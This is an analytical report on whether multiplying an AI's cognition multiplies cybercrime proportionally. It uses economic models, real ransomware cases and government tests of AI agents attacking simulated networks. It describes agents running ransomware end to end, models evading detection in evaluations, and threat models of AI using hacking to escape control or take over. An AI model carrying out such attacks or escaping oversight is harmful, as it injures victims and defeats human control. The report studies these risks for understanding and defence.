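# Does scaling up an AI's cognition scale up cybercrime in proportion?

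## What does the scaling argument claim?

Cybercrime for profit is the use of computers and networks to extort, steal or defraud. In ransomware attacks, the best-known form, criminals break into an organisation's systems, encrypt its files and demand money to unlock them. Other criminals steal bank details or cryptocurrency, or trick people into sending money. Ransoms alone brought in more than $1 billion in 2023, according to an estimate that Andrew Witty, chief executive of the health company UnitedHealth Group, cited to the US Congress (Witty 2024, *Testimony of Andrew Witty*).

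People used to do nearly all the skilled work in such crimes. AI models now do a growing share of it, often as agents, which use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. A model differs from a skilled hacker in that its operator can scale its cognition by copying it, speeding it up or letting it think longer about one task. The scaling argument is that multiplying an AI's cognition multiplies cybercrime by about the same factor, so a hundredfold increase in thinking would lead to about a hundred times as much crime.

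### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Cybercrime is mostly thinking work, which a person or a program can do at a computer.
2. Skilled labour limits how much of it happens. There are far more vulnerable targets than people able to attack them.
3. A capable AI supplies that labour, in as many copies as its operator can pay to run and at a low cost per copy.
4. Therefore the output of cybercrime grows in proportion to the number and speed of the copies.

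The least controversial of these is that cybercrime is mostly thinking work. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron describe a case from the summer of 2025 in which a criminal used Anthropic's model Claude to break into networks, choose which data to steal, set the ransom and write the extortion emails.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, make the fullest case that labour is the scarce input. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. They reason that, with defences this weak, criminals would attack many more firms if they had the staff. They also cite research on the Conti ransomware gang, which advertised vacancies that required considerable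 training. This evidence is indirect, and Murphy and Stone name a second limit on attacks, the fear of arrest. A gang that holds back out of fear would not launch a hundred times as many attacks if it had a hundred times the workers. They expect AI to weaken this limit too, because investigators identify attackers partly by habits and reused tools that an AI need not share.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, February 2026) is the clearest source for the step from cheap labour to more crime. It assumes a criminal who has technical skill and the best AI agents, and who is limited mainly by human labour. This criminal wants the largest total profit from a large, varied population of victims, and does not much care which of them pay. Low success rates are then no obstacle. If an attempt costs $1 and a success brings $10,000, the attempts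 are profitable as long as more than one in 10,000 succeeds.

Zhuo and colleagues take this description of a criminal from *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which gives a short formula for the value of an attack. An exploit is a working method of abusing a flaw in software.

*value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit*

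The formula explains why criminals have concentrated on popular software. A flaw in a program with 10,000 users costs less to find than one in a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Cheap AI lowers the cost of finding flaws, which makes obscure programs worth attacking. Errors hardly matter because, as Carlini and colleagues note, if 10% of the exploits fail because the model reported a nonexistent flaw, the criminal loses only 10% of the value.

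This shows only that the extra attacks can be profitable. That isn't enough to support the argument, because a profitable attack can still bring in much less than earlier ones. In the formula, the programs that become worth attacking have few users, so the number of exploits will tend to rise faster than the number of victims.

Another objection is that criminals may not rely on agents at all, because a break-in calls for stealth and discipline and agents are unpredictable. Zhuo and colleagues reply that phishing kits, ready-made packages for stealing passwords with fake messages and websites, were also unreliable at first, and criminals adopted them because they were profitable. They add that automating part of the work is enough to change the economics of a crime. That is plausible, but if people still do the rest, their work may become a bottleneck that limits the whole operation.

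### Copies, speed and longer thinking

The three ways of scaling cognition would help a criminal differently, even if they used the same computing power. More copies let a gang work on more victims at once. More speed gets the same operation done sooner, which matters most when attackers are racing defenders. Murphy and Stone, for example, expect AI to shorten the time between the publication of a software flaw and the first attacks on people who have not yet installed the fix. An AI that thinks longer about one task could succeed more often by finding ways into systems that a quick look would miss, or could find more worth taking once inside.

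The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is good at work that divides into parts. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 5* illustrates the difference with a search for a fact on the internet. Someone who thinks ten times as fast will find it ten times as soon, but ten people searching at once will find it only a little sooner than one person would. Breaking into one particular bank may resemble her example, but probing ten thousand unconnected firms for weaknesses consists of separate tasks, so many copies of an AI should do nearly as well at it as one faster AI.

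The effects of copying and speed also multiply. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a powerful AI running as millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 10 times human speed, a million instances would do the thinking of ten million people. Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit such a system.

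Carlini and colleagues ran a small test of what more thought per victim might bring. They searched half a million emails of 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, for passwords. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of what it flagged was correct. The scanner cost $1.50 to run and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, so finding about twice as many passwords cost at least forty times as much. Although the test compared two different tools rather than one model given more time, and the prices are from early 2025, the yield per victim rose much less than the spending.

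### One operation from start to finish

In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that passes claims and payments between American pharmacies, doctors and insurers. Ransomware criminals normally start by choosing a target and looking for a way in, but Witty's account begins when they already had a valid login. On 12 February they used it on a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity on top of the password. They then moved between the company's systems and copied data out. On 21 February a group calling itself ALPHV or BlackCat encrypted Change's systems.

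The group then demanded a ransom. Witty told Congress that the decision to pay was his own and one of the hardest he had ever made. Researchers watching the group's cryptocurrency wallets put the payment at $22 million in Bitcoin, according to ITPro's *UnitedHealth Group admits to paying ransom after Change Healthcare cyber attack*.

The criminals still had to divide the money. ALPHV worked with affiliates, outsiders who carry out the break-in for a share of the ransom. *How the ransomware attack at Change Healthcare went down* (2024) reports that the affiliate in this case complained online that the group's leaders had kept the entire $22 million, and said that the affiliate still had the stolen data. The only evidence for the complaint is the affiliate's own post and a link to a Bitcoin transaction, but the group did shut down at about that time and posted a fake police seizure notice.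 Whoever held the coins still had to complete the last stage, cash-out, which means turning stolen access, data or cryptocurrency into money the criminal can spend.

More AI cognition would have helped with some parts of this operation more than others. Agents could have tried more stolen logins, mapped the network faster and sorted the copied files, which might have cut nine days to one. But the payment depended on an executive's decision, and how it was split depended on whether one criminal would keep a promise to another. It is hard to see how a hundred copies of a model would have helped much with either.

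### Four measures of output

"More cybercrime" can mean more attempts to break in, more successful intrusions, more revenue for criminals, or more harm to victims. Harm is what victims lose, including through interrupted business and the cost of repair. These four measures can differ widely. UnitedHealth, by Witty's count, repels an attempted intrusion every 70 seconds, or more than 450,000 a year. One successful intrusion brought criminals $22 million, and by late April the company had advanced more than $6.5 billion in early payments and interest-free loans to keep medical providers solvent. Those advances give an idea of how far the disruption exceeded the ransom, though they are not losses.

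The ratio of harm to revenue was even higher for WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself from computer to computer in 2017. Murphy and Stone put the economic losses above $4 billion and the payments to the attackers at about $250,000, or some $16,000 of harm for every dollar of revenue. Investigators traced the attack to North Korea and its purpose remains unclear, so it is a poor guide to ordinary extortion, but it does show that an attack can cause great harm while bringing in little revenue.

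Economists describe how strongly an output responds to an input by its elasticity, the percentage rise in output for a one per cent rise in the input. An elasticity of 1 is proportional growth, and the scaling argument amounts to the claim that the elasticity of cybercrime with respect to AI cognition is about 1. For large changes the formula is

*elasticity = log(output multiple) ÷ log(input multiple)*

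In a hypothetical example, a gang makes 1,000 attempts a month, and one in a hundred succeeds, which gives 10 intrusions. Two of the victims pay $100,000 each. The gang then runs a hundred times as many copies of its AI and makes 100,000 attempts. It had already tried the easiest targets, so the success rate drops to one in a thousand, which gives 100 intrusions. The new victims are smaller and better prepared, so only ten of the 100 pay, at an average of $40,000. Every victim, paying or not, spends $50,000 on recovery.

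| | Before | After | Multiple | Elasticity with respect to cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Intrusions | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Criminal revenue | $200,000 | $400,000 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Harm (recovery costs only) | $500,000 | $5 million | 10 | 0.50 |

Attempts have risen a hundredfold, but revenue has only doubled. The table's elasticity of 0.15 for revenue is the product of the elasticities at each stage: 1 for attempts, 0.5 for intrusions with respect to attempts, and 0.3 for revenue with respect to intrusions. A low elasticity at one stage therefore limits growth at every later stage, however well the earlier ones scale. Harm has risen tenfold, in line with intrusions rather than revenue, because victims who refuse to pay must still rebuild their systems.

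### Criminals with an AI, or an AI by itself

Zhuo, Carlini, Murphy and their co-authors all have in mind human criminals who use AI as they would any other tool or hired hand. The older and more sweeping versions of the argument concern an AI that acts for itself.

Bostrom listed hacking among the "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. According to Grace's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, such an AI could use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and to escape human control. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation.

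Holden Karnofsky's argument does not depend on such superiority. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he supposes an AI that merely matches a human working remotely. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that whoever trained it could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and grow to billions. Karnofsky is arguing that AIs could defeat humanity, which requires enough AIs with enough resources but does not require their income to rise in proportion to their numbers. A self-financing criminal AI would come closer to needing proportional income, because if a hundredfold increase in computing costs only doubles its revenue, that revenue will soon be too small to pay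 for the next increase.

In a review of Bostrom's book that Grace quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. A reader who commented on *Superintelligence 5* made a similar point about adding more minds. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000 as the profession grew. Other readers replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. Either way, adding scientists brought less than proportional results. The comparison with crime is loose, however, because a fraud that works on one victim may work on thousands, while a scientific discovery can be made only once.

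The cases recorded in 2026 involve criminals using AI. In July the security firm Sysdig reported an attack it named JadePuffer, the first ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from end to end. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the agent stole credentials, worked out the cause of a failed login in 31 seconds, encrypted 1,342 configuration items in a company's database and left a ransom note. The agent never saved the decryption key, so paying the ransom could not have recovered the data. However, hackers had helped prepare the attack, according to CNN Indonesia's *Minim Tangan Manusia, Ransomware AI Bisa Serang Korban Sendiri* (2026). In November *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the gang behind the Aur0ra ransomware had given stolen credentials to AI agents and let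 the agents spread through victims' networks. The same week *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) described an attack in which a human operator and an agent divided the work.

The argument's premises depend on whether a gang is using the AI or the AI is acting alone. A gang already has people who can rent servers, negotiate and launder money, so it gains from AI wherever those people are overstretched. An AI with no accomplices would have to find its own computers and a way to cash out.

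### The weaker claim

One can accept that cybercrime is mostly thinking work, that the supply of skilled labour has limited it and that AI makes this labour cheap, and still reject the conclusion that cybercrime scales in proportion to an AI's cognition. The weaker claim is that scaling cognition increases cybercrime less than proportionally, with an elasticity between 0 and 1. The elasticity could exceed 1 for a time if longer thinking opened up targets that no number of quick attempts would have reached.

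A wide range of outcomes lies between the strict claim and the weaker one. If the elasticity of criminal revenue is 1, a hundredfold increase in cognition multiplies revenue by 100. At 0.5 it multiplies revenue by 10, and at 0.15 by only about 2. Even a doubling of 2023's ransoms would add $1 billion a year, and the harm to victims could grow by much more.

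## How far does output grow when only part of the work speeds up?

The elasticity depends on how much of a crime an AI can speed up and how much the rest of the work limits the criminals. Three standard formulas cover the possibilities: one for the time a single case takes, one for the number of cases a gang can finish in a month, and one for operations in which thinking can partly replace other inputs.

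### Time per case

Suppose an extortion case takes 100 hours, from choosing a victim to having money to spend. Sixty of those hours are thinking work, which an AI can speed up. The other 40 are spent on things it can't speed up, such as waiting for the victim's directors to decide. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast does the 60 hours of work in 36 minutes, so the whole case takes 40.6 hours, about 2.5 times as fast as before. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the other 40 hours, so the gang could never finish the case more than 2.5 times as fast.

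This is Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer. The new time is the part that does not speed up, plus the part that does divided by how much faster it goes. The gain is the old time divided by the new time:

*gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)*

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the work that speeds up, and N is how many times faster that work becomes. However large N is, the gain cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p).

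A gang whose cases were nearly all thinking work would gain far more. If thinking took 95 of every 100 hours, the limit would be 20 times the output, and an AI 100 times as fast would achieve almost 17 times. With 99 hours of thinking, the same AI would raise output about 50 times, half the limit, because the one slow hour would take about as long as all the sped-up thinking. Once an AI is fast, giving it more of the work raises output more than making it faster. For the gang with 60 hours of thinking work, going from 100 to 1,000 times faster would add almost nothing, but handing ten of the slow hours to the AI would raise the limit from 2.5 to 3.3 times.

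*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to work with AI agents. The agents take the place of processors, and the part that doesn't speed up is whatever is so new that a person has to think it through. Adding agents therefore does little to speed up a novel task. The paper's simulations illustrate this model but do not test it.

Amdahl's law concerns the length of one case, but a gang can work on many at once. The number of cases it can handle depends on what fills the 40 slow hours. If the gang spends them waiting, it can wait for a hundred victims as easily as for one, while copies of the AI open new cases. If gang members spend them working, the same limit applies to the number of cases. Members with 1,000 working hours a month between them can handle 10 cases at 100 hours each or 25 at 40 hours each, again 2.5 times as many.

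Some work, such as maintaining the ransomware, serves all victims at once. If that work took up the 40 hours each month, a hundred copies could deal with a hundred times as many victims in the remaining 60. This is the idea behind Gustafson's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* presents as the counterpoint to Amdahl's law. People can use extra processors to do more routine work in the same time, instead of finishing a fixed job sooner.

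### Cases per month

When many cases run side by side, they all pass through the same stages. A gang can finish only as many cases a month as its narrowest stage can handle:

*cases per month = the smallest capacity of any stage*

A hypothetical gang works in three stages. Each month, one copy of its AI can break into 10 companies, its negotiators can deal with 25 victims, and its launderers can cash out 8 ransoms. Because one victim in five pays, the launderers can handle the ransoms from 40 break-ins. The table gives each stage's capacity in victims per month.

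| | Break-ins | Negotiation | Cash-out | Cases finished | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy | 10 | 25 | 40 | 10 | Break-ins |
| 2 copies | 20 | 25 | 40 | 20 | Break-ins |
| 10 copies | 100 | 25 | 40 | 25 | Negotiation |
| 100 copies | 1,000 | 25 | 40 | 25 | Negotiation |
| 100 copies, and AI drafts the negotiators' messages | 1,000 | 75 | 40 | 40 | Cash-out |

The second copy doubles the number of cases, in line with the scaling argument. A third adds only five, because the negotiators cannot keep up, and the next 97 add nothing. If AI then drafts the negotiators' messages and so triples the number of victims they can deal with, cash-out becomes the bottleneck and the gang finishes 40 cases. Cognition has now grown a hundredfold and cases fourfold, an overall elasticity of 0.3. The elasticity was 1 at the start and 0 soon afterwards. Extrapolating from the first doubling would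 have predicted 1,000 cases a month.

In *Constraint Migration*, Phetmanee (2026) proves the general rules for pipelines of this kind. Throughput, the number of cases finished in a given time, rises only if every bottleneck stage gets faster, so if two stages tie for slowest, speeding up just one doesn't raise it. If some stages need a person whom AI cannot speed up, throughput can never exceed the capacity of the slowest of those stages. The same rules apply to defenders. If a security team's investigators are already behind, an AI that raises alarms ten times as fast will not help the team stop more attacks.

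Phetmanee leaves out queues, repeated work and the way attackers and defenders respond to each other, and uses no data. The model also omits choices that real gangs have. A gang that breaks into 100 companies but has time to negotiate with only 25 can pick the 25 richest, so criminal revenue may rise faster than the number of cases. The other 75 companies may still suffer, because the gang can encrypt their files anyway or sell the access to someone else. Harm could therefore keep rising after revenue levels off.

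A gang can also move people to the bottleneck. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model a worker who spreads the time saved by automation across the remaining tasks. Automating one task therefore changes the gain from automating the others. If hackers replaced by the AI can learn to negotiate, the gang will soon be able to handle more than 25 victims a month.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, conclude that the gains from automation depend on how many steps in a workflow suit AI and on how those steps cluster. An agent that can find a victim, break in and sort the stolen files in one run needs a person only at the end. If someone has to check its work between steps, copies of the agent spend much of their time waiting.

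### When thinking can replace other inputs

Sometimes a gang can use thinking in place of something else. An AI that picks out the victims most likely to pay, for example, lets the same negotiators bring in more money. Economists describe such cases with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. It is a kind of average of the inputs, with a parameter for how easily plenty of one makes up for a shortage of another:

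*Y = (aC^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r)*

Y is output, here criminal revenue. C is cognition, K is everything else the gang needs, and a is the weight on cognition. The parameter r measures how easily one input can replace the other. When r is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes, and when r is below 0, both are essential.

Let a be 0.5 and r be −1, and start with both inputs at 1, so that revenue is also 1. Ten times the cognition gives 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times the revenue. A hundred times gives 1.98, and unlimited cognition gives 2. Other values of r lead to very different results:

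| r | Revenue with 10 times the cognition | With 100 times | With unlimited cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.33 (very hard to substitute) | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| −1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 3.16 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 (easy to substitute) | 4.33 | 30.25 | No limit |
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 50.5 | No limit |

When r is 0 or more, revenue grows without limit as cognition increases. But even if cognition and the other inputs are perfect substitutes, a hundredfold increase in cognition multiplies revenue by only about 50, because the other half of the inputs has not grown.

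The elasticity also changes as cognition grows. At the start, an extra 1% of cognition adds 0.5% to revenue whether r is 0.5 or −1. Once cognition has grown a hundredfold, an extra 1% adds 0.9% at r = 0.5, where growth approaches proportional, but only 0.01% at r = −1.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, notes that Amdahl's law is the case r = −1. With that value of r, setting a to 0.6 gives the extortion case above, with its limit of 2.5. The formula approaches the narrowest-stage rule as r falls towards minus infinity. People who accept the scaling argument and people who reject it can therefore agree on the formula but disagree about r, or about how much of the work counts as cognition.

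Spending the savings from the faster part on the other parts can raise these limits. Benjamin Jones considers a research laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines, with r at −1. If the machines became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, the laboratory would make progress 1.5 times as fast. But it would no longer need to spend much on machines, and could use the savings to hire 50% more people, which would multiply progress by another 1.5, to 2.25 in all. By the same reasoning, a gang that had spent equally on cognition and everything else could raise its limit from 2 to 4, if it could find more negotiators and launderers at the old price.

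### Weak links in the wider economy

Economists have recently applied this arithmetic to how much AI will speed up economic growth. They call the tasks that hold back the rest weak links. The idea owes much to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but has not made anyone 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute.

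Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if AI made some tasks infinitely productive and left the others alone. The gain depends on the share of the economy, s, that those tasks account for, and on how hard it is to substitute for the rest. For values of r below 0 it is

*gain = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(−1/r)*

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so at r = −1 infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2%. Infinite productivity in all cognitive tasks, an estimated third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth at the paper's preferred value of r, about −2.3. At r = −0.33, it would more than triple output.

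Some evidence suggests that r is below 0 in the economy at large. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%. We would expect this if more computing power is of little use without more of everything else. For research, Benjamin Jones cites earlier work he co-authored that estimated r separately in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Every estimate was negative, and the median was about −1.

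These figures may underestimate how much criminal output would grow, because criminals can switch to another type of crime. A gang that is short of negotiators can steal cryptocurrency instead of demanding a ransom, whereas a research team that needs a particle accelerator cannot do without one. Such switching would make r higher for total criminal revenue than for any one type of crime.

Not all economists expect weak links to hold growth back for long. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes explosive within six years, and bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti also find that growth can explode, but only once AI has taken over the last weak links. Much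 therefore depends on how fast the slow part of the work shrinks. Benjamin Jones calculates that, with r at −1, infinitely capable machines could speed up research 225-fold if they took over 90% of what human researchers now do, but only fourfold if they took over 25%.

Weak links can make it easier for criminals to cause harm. Charles Jones warns that they may speed up the risks from AI even as they slow the benefits, because damage to one link can do a lot of harm. He gives the hacking of the financial system as an example. A gang needs every stage of its own operation to work before it can collect a ransom, but it can cause harm by breaking just one stage of someone else's, as happened at Change Healthcare.

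### When growth is proportional

Doubling every input to ordinary production at least doubles the output, because the same process can be run twice. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from this observation. Similarly, a second gang with its own AI, negotiators, launderers and victims should earn about as much as the first. Scaling up cognition multiplies only the AI, so proportional growth in crime requires two further conditions. First, cognition must be able to supply each of the other scarce inputs, or the gang must be able to buy it with the proceeds at a price that does not rise. Second, there must be enough targets that the thousandth victim is as easy to attack, and as profitable, as the tenth.

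To finish 1,000 cases a month, the invented gang would need 40 times its original negotiation capacity and 25 times its original cash-out capacity. If it could hire both at the old price, and the new victims paid as often and as much as the old ones, its revenue would rise a hundredfold. If launderers instead responded to the extra demand by raising their fee from 20% to 60% of each ransom, the gang would keep 40% instead of 80%, and its revenue after fees would rise only fiftyfold.

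The copies must also do different things. Trammell observes that two research teams who write the same paper produce no more than one team would. Similarly, if every copy of an AI finds the same software flaw, together they have found only one. Proportional growth is therefore more plausible for carrying out attacks, which can be repeated on new victims, than for inventing them. Trammell also suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Copies of one model likewise tend to share its biases, so they may all overlook the same weakness.

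Of the four measures of output, attempts come closest to meeting these conditions, because a gang needs little except computing power and a list of addresses to make more attempts. Among crimes that bring in money, bulk fraud probably comes closest, if an AI can write to the victims, answer their questions and persuade them to send small sums through ordinary payment services. Extortion of large companies is much further from meeting the conditions, because the number of large companies is limited and each has to decide to pay.

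## How much more can an AI break into when it is given more compute?

More compute helps an AI break into networks, but the gains are much less than proportional when it uses the extra compute on a single target. The best measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models. AISI measures inference compute (the computing power used to run a trained model) in tokens, the units of text a model reads or writes.

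### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI tests AI agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks they can attack without harming anyone. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network, and an attacker needs 32 steps to take it over completely. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system and takes seven steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) tested seven models, released from August 2024 to February 2026, on these two ranges and varied how many tokens each model could use.

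The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones with 10 million tokens, and the newest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Progress rose with the logarithm of the tokens, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps. A 59% gain from ten times the tokens is an elasticity of 0.2.

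The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, mostly the quicker ones. A human expert would need about 6 hours for those 22 steps, out of an estimated 14 for the whole attack. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, which AISI by then estimated would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

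AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. On this evidence, a gang that stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would never have taken over the network, no matter how many copies of the model it ran.

Not every model keeps improving with more compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on The Last Ones. Three were still making progress at 100 million tokens, but the oldest and the newest had levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, the newer version of Mythos Preview, was already completing most of the steps.

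These two ranges are easier than many real networks. The agents had access to the network from the start, there were no active defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

### Zero Energy

AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. Even so, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

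GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to remain unbeaten for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

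Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways in which the test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. No security team was watching, so the test does not show whether they could have avoided detection. A configuration error also gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the network. The network's small size could have helped them by leaving less to search, or hindered them by offering fewer ways in.

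In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Zero Energy had no defenders, which may have mattered a good deal, since the new model was hardly better at staying hidden.

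Once a model succeeds every time, longer runs cannot raise its success rate. A criminal with spare compute would then do better to attack more networks. Attacking a hundred networks like Zero Energy under the same conditions would probably produce close to a hundred intrusions, although 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

### Why the returns are logarithmic

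AISI also uses shorter tests, in which an agent has to find and exploit particular weaknesses. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular, found the same pattern in these tests, with each doubling of the token budget adding about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

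Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain the pattern by looking at tasks one at a time. The number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies fairly little from run to run. The model nearly always fails with far fewer tokens than that, and usually succeeds with far more. Suppose eight tasks need 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 million tokens. A budget of 16 million is enough for five of them, 32 million for six and 64 million for seven. Each doubling adds one task but takes twice as many extra tokens as the doubling before it.

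The number of tokens a task needs depends largely on how long it would take a skilled person. AISI compared the two for 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, using the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each task. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. Token use follows a power law in human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, where 1 would mean exact proportion.

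Going by those round numbers, an agent's token use seems to rise faster than the time a person needs. An hour-long task takes a person 60 times as long as a one-minute task, but an agent uses about a thousand times as many tokens on it. AISI's estimates of the longest cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time show a similar pattern. When the budget grew 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the limit rose from about 2 hours to 14 for the best models and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for another recent model. These six- and sevenfold gains correspond to an elasticity of about 0.6, well above the 0.2 for progress through The Last Ones.

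It is debatable whether this counts as diminishing returns. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* argues that bigger jobs take more work for an AI, as they do for a person, and that the AI's cost stays at a roughly constant fraction of the human cost as long as the job is within its ability. That would support the scaling argument, since ten times the compute would do ten times the work. Returns get worse near the limit of the AI's ability. For work that is easy to check, the same post guesses that eight times the compute might then double the length of task an AI can manage, an elasticity of one third. Hacking is often easy to check, because an agent can test whether an exploit works.

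### One hard target or many easy ones

AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5 percentage points per doubling. If gains continue at this rate, another tenfold increase to 500 million tokens (about 3.3 doublings) would raise the success rate to about 47%. A criminal would then use ten times the compute to succeed about 1.6 times as often, so each success would take about 6.4 times as much compute. Using the same 500 million tokens on ten similar targets, with 50 million for each, would yield about three successes without raising the compute needed per success.

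| Compute | Chance of success on one target | Cost per success on one target | Expected successes over many similar targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 47% | 6.4 | 3 |
| 100 | 63% | 47 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 376 | 300 |

In this example, depth (more thinking about one target) has an elasticity of about 0.2, close to the elasticity for progress through The Last Ones. Breadth (more targets, with the same amount of thinking about each) has an elasticity of 1, as long as similar targets remain and defenders don't adapt.

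Using more tokens per attempt helps much more when success is still rare. If the success rate starts at 1% and gains 5 points with each doubling of tokens, ten times the tokens raises it to nearly 18%, so successes grow faster than spending. The cost per success falls until the success rate reaches about 7%, and then rises. AISI and Irregular found a similar dip in their own tests of difficult tasks. They attribute the rise to extra tokens eventually going into runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it cannot solve.

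A criminal with plenty of targets would do best to stop near the dip and move on to another target. Meir, Keidar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Reset-and-Discard (ReD) Improves Coverage at every Budget under Inference Power-Law Scaling*, which studies models on questions with checkable answers. Having the model work on each question until it solves it brings diminishing returns in the number solved, so they propose starting fresh on another question instead.

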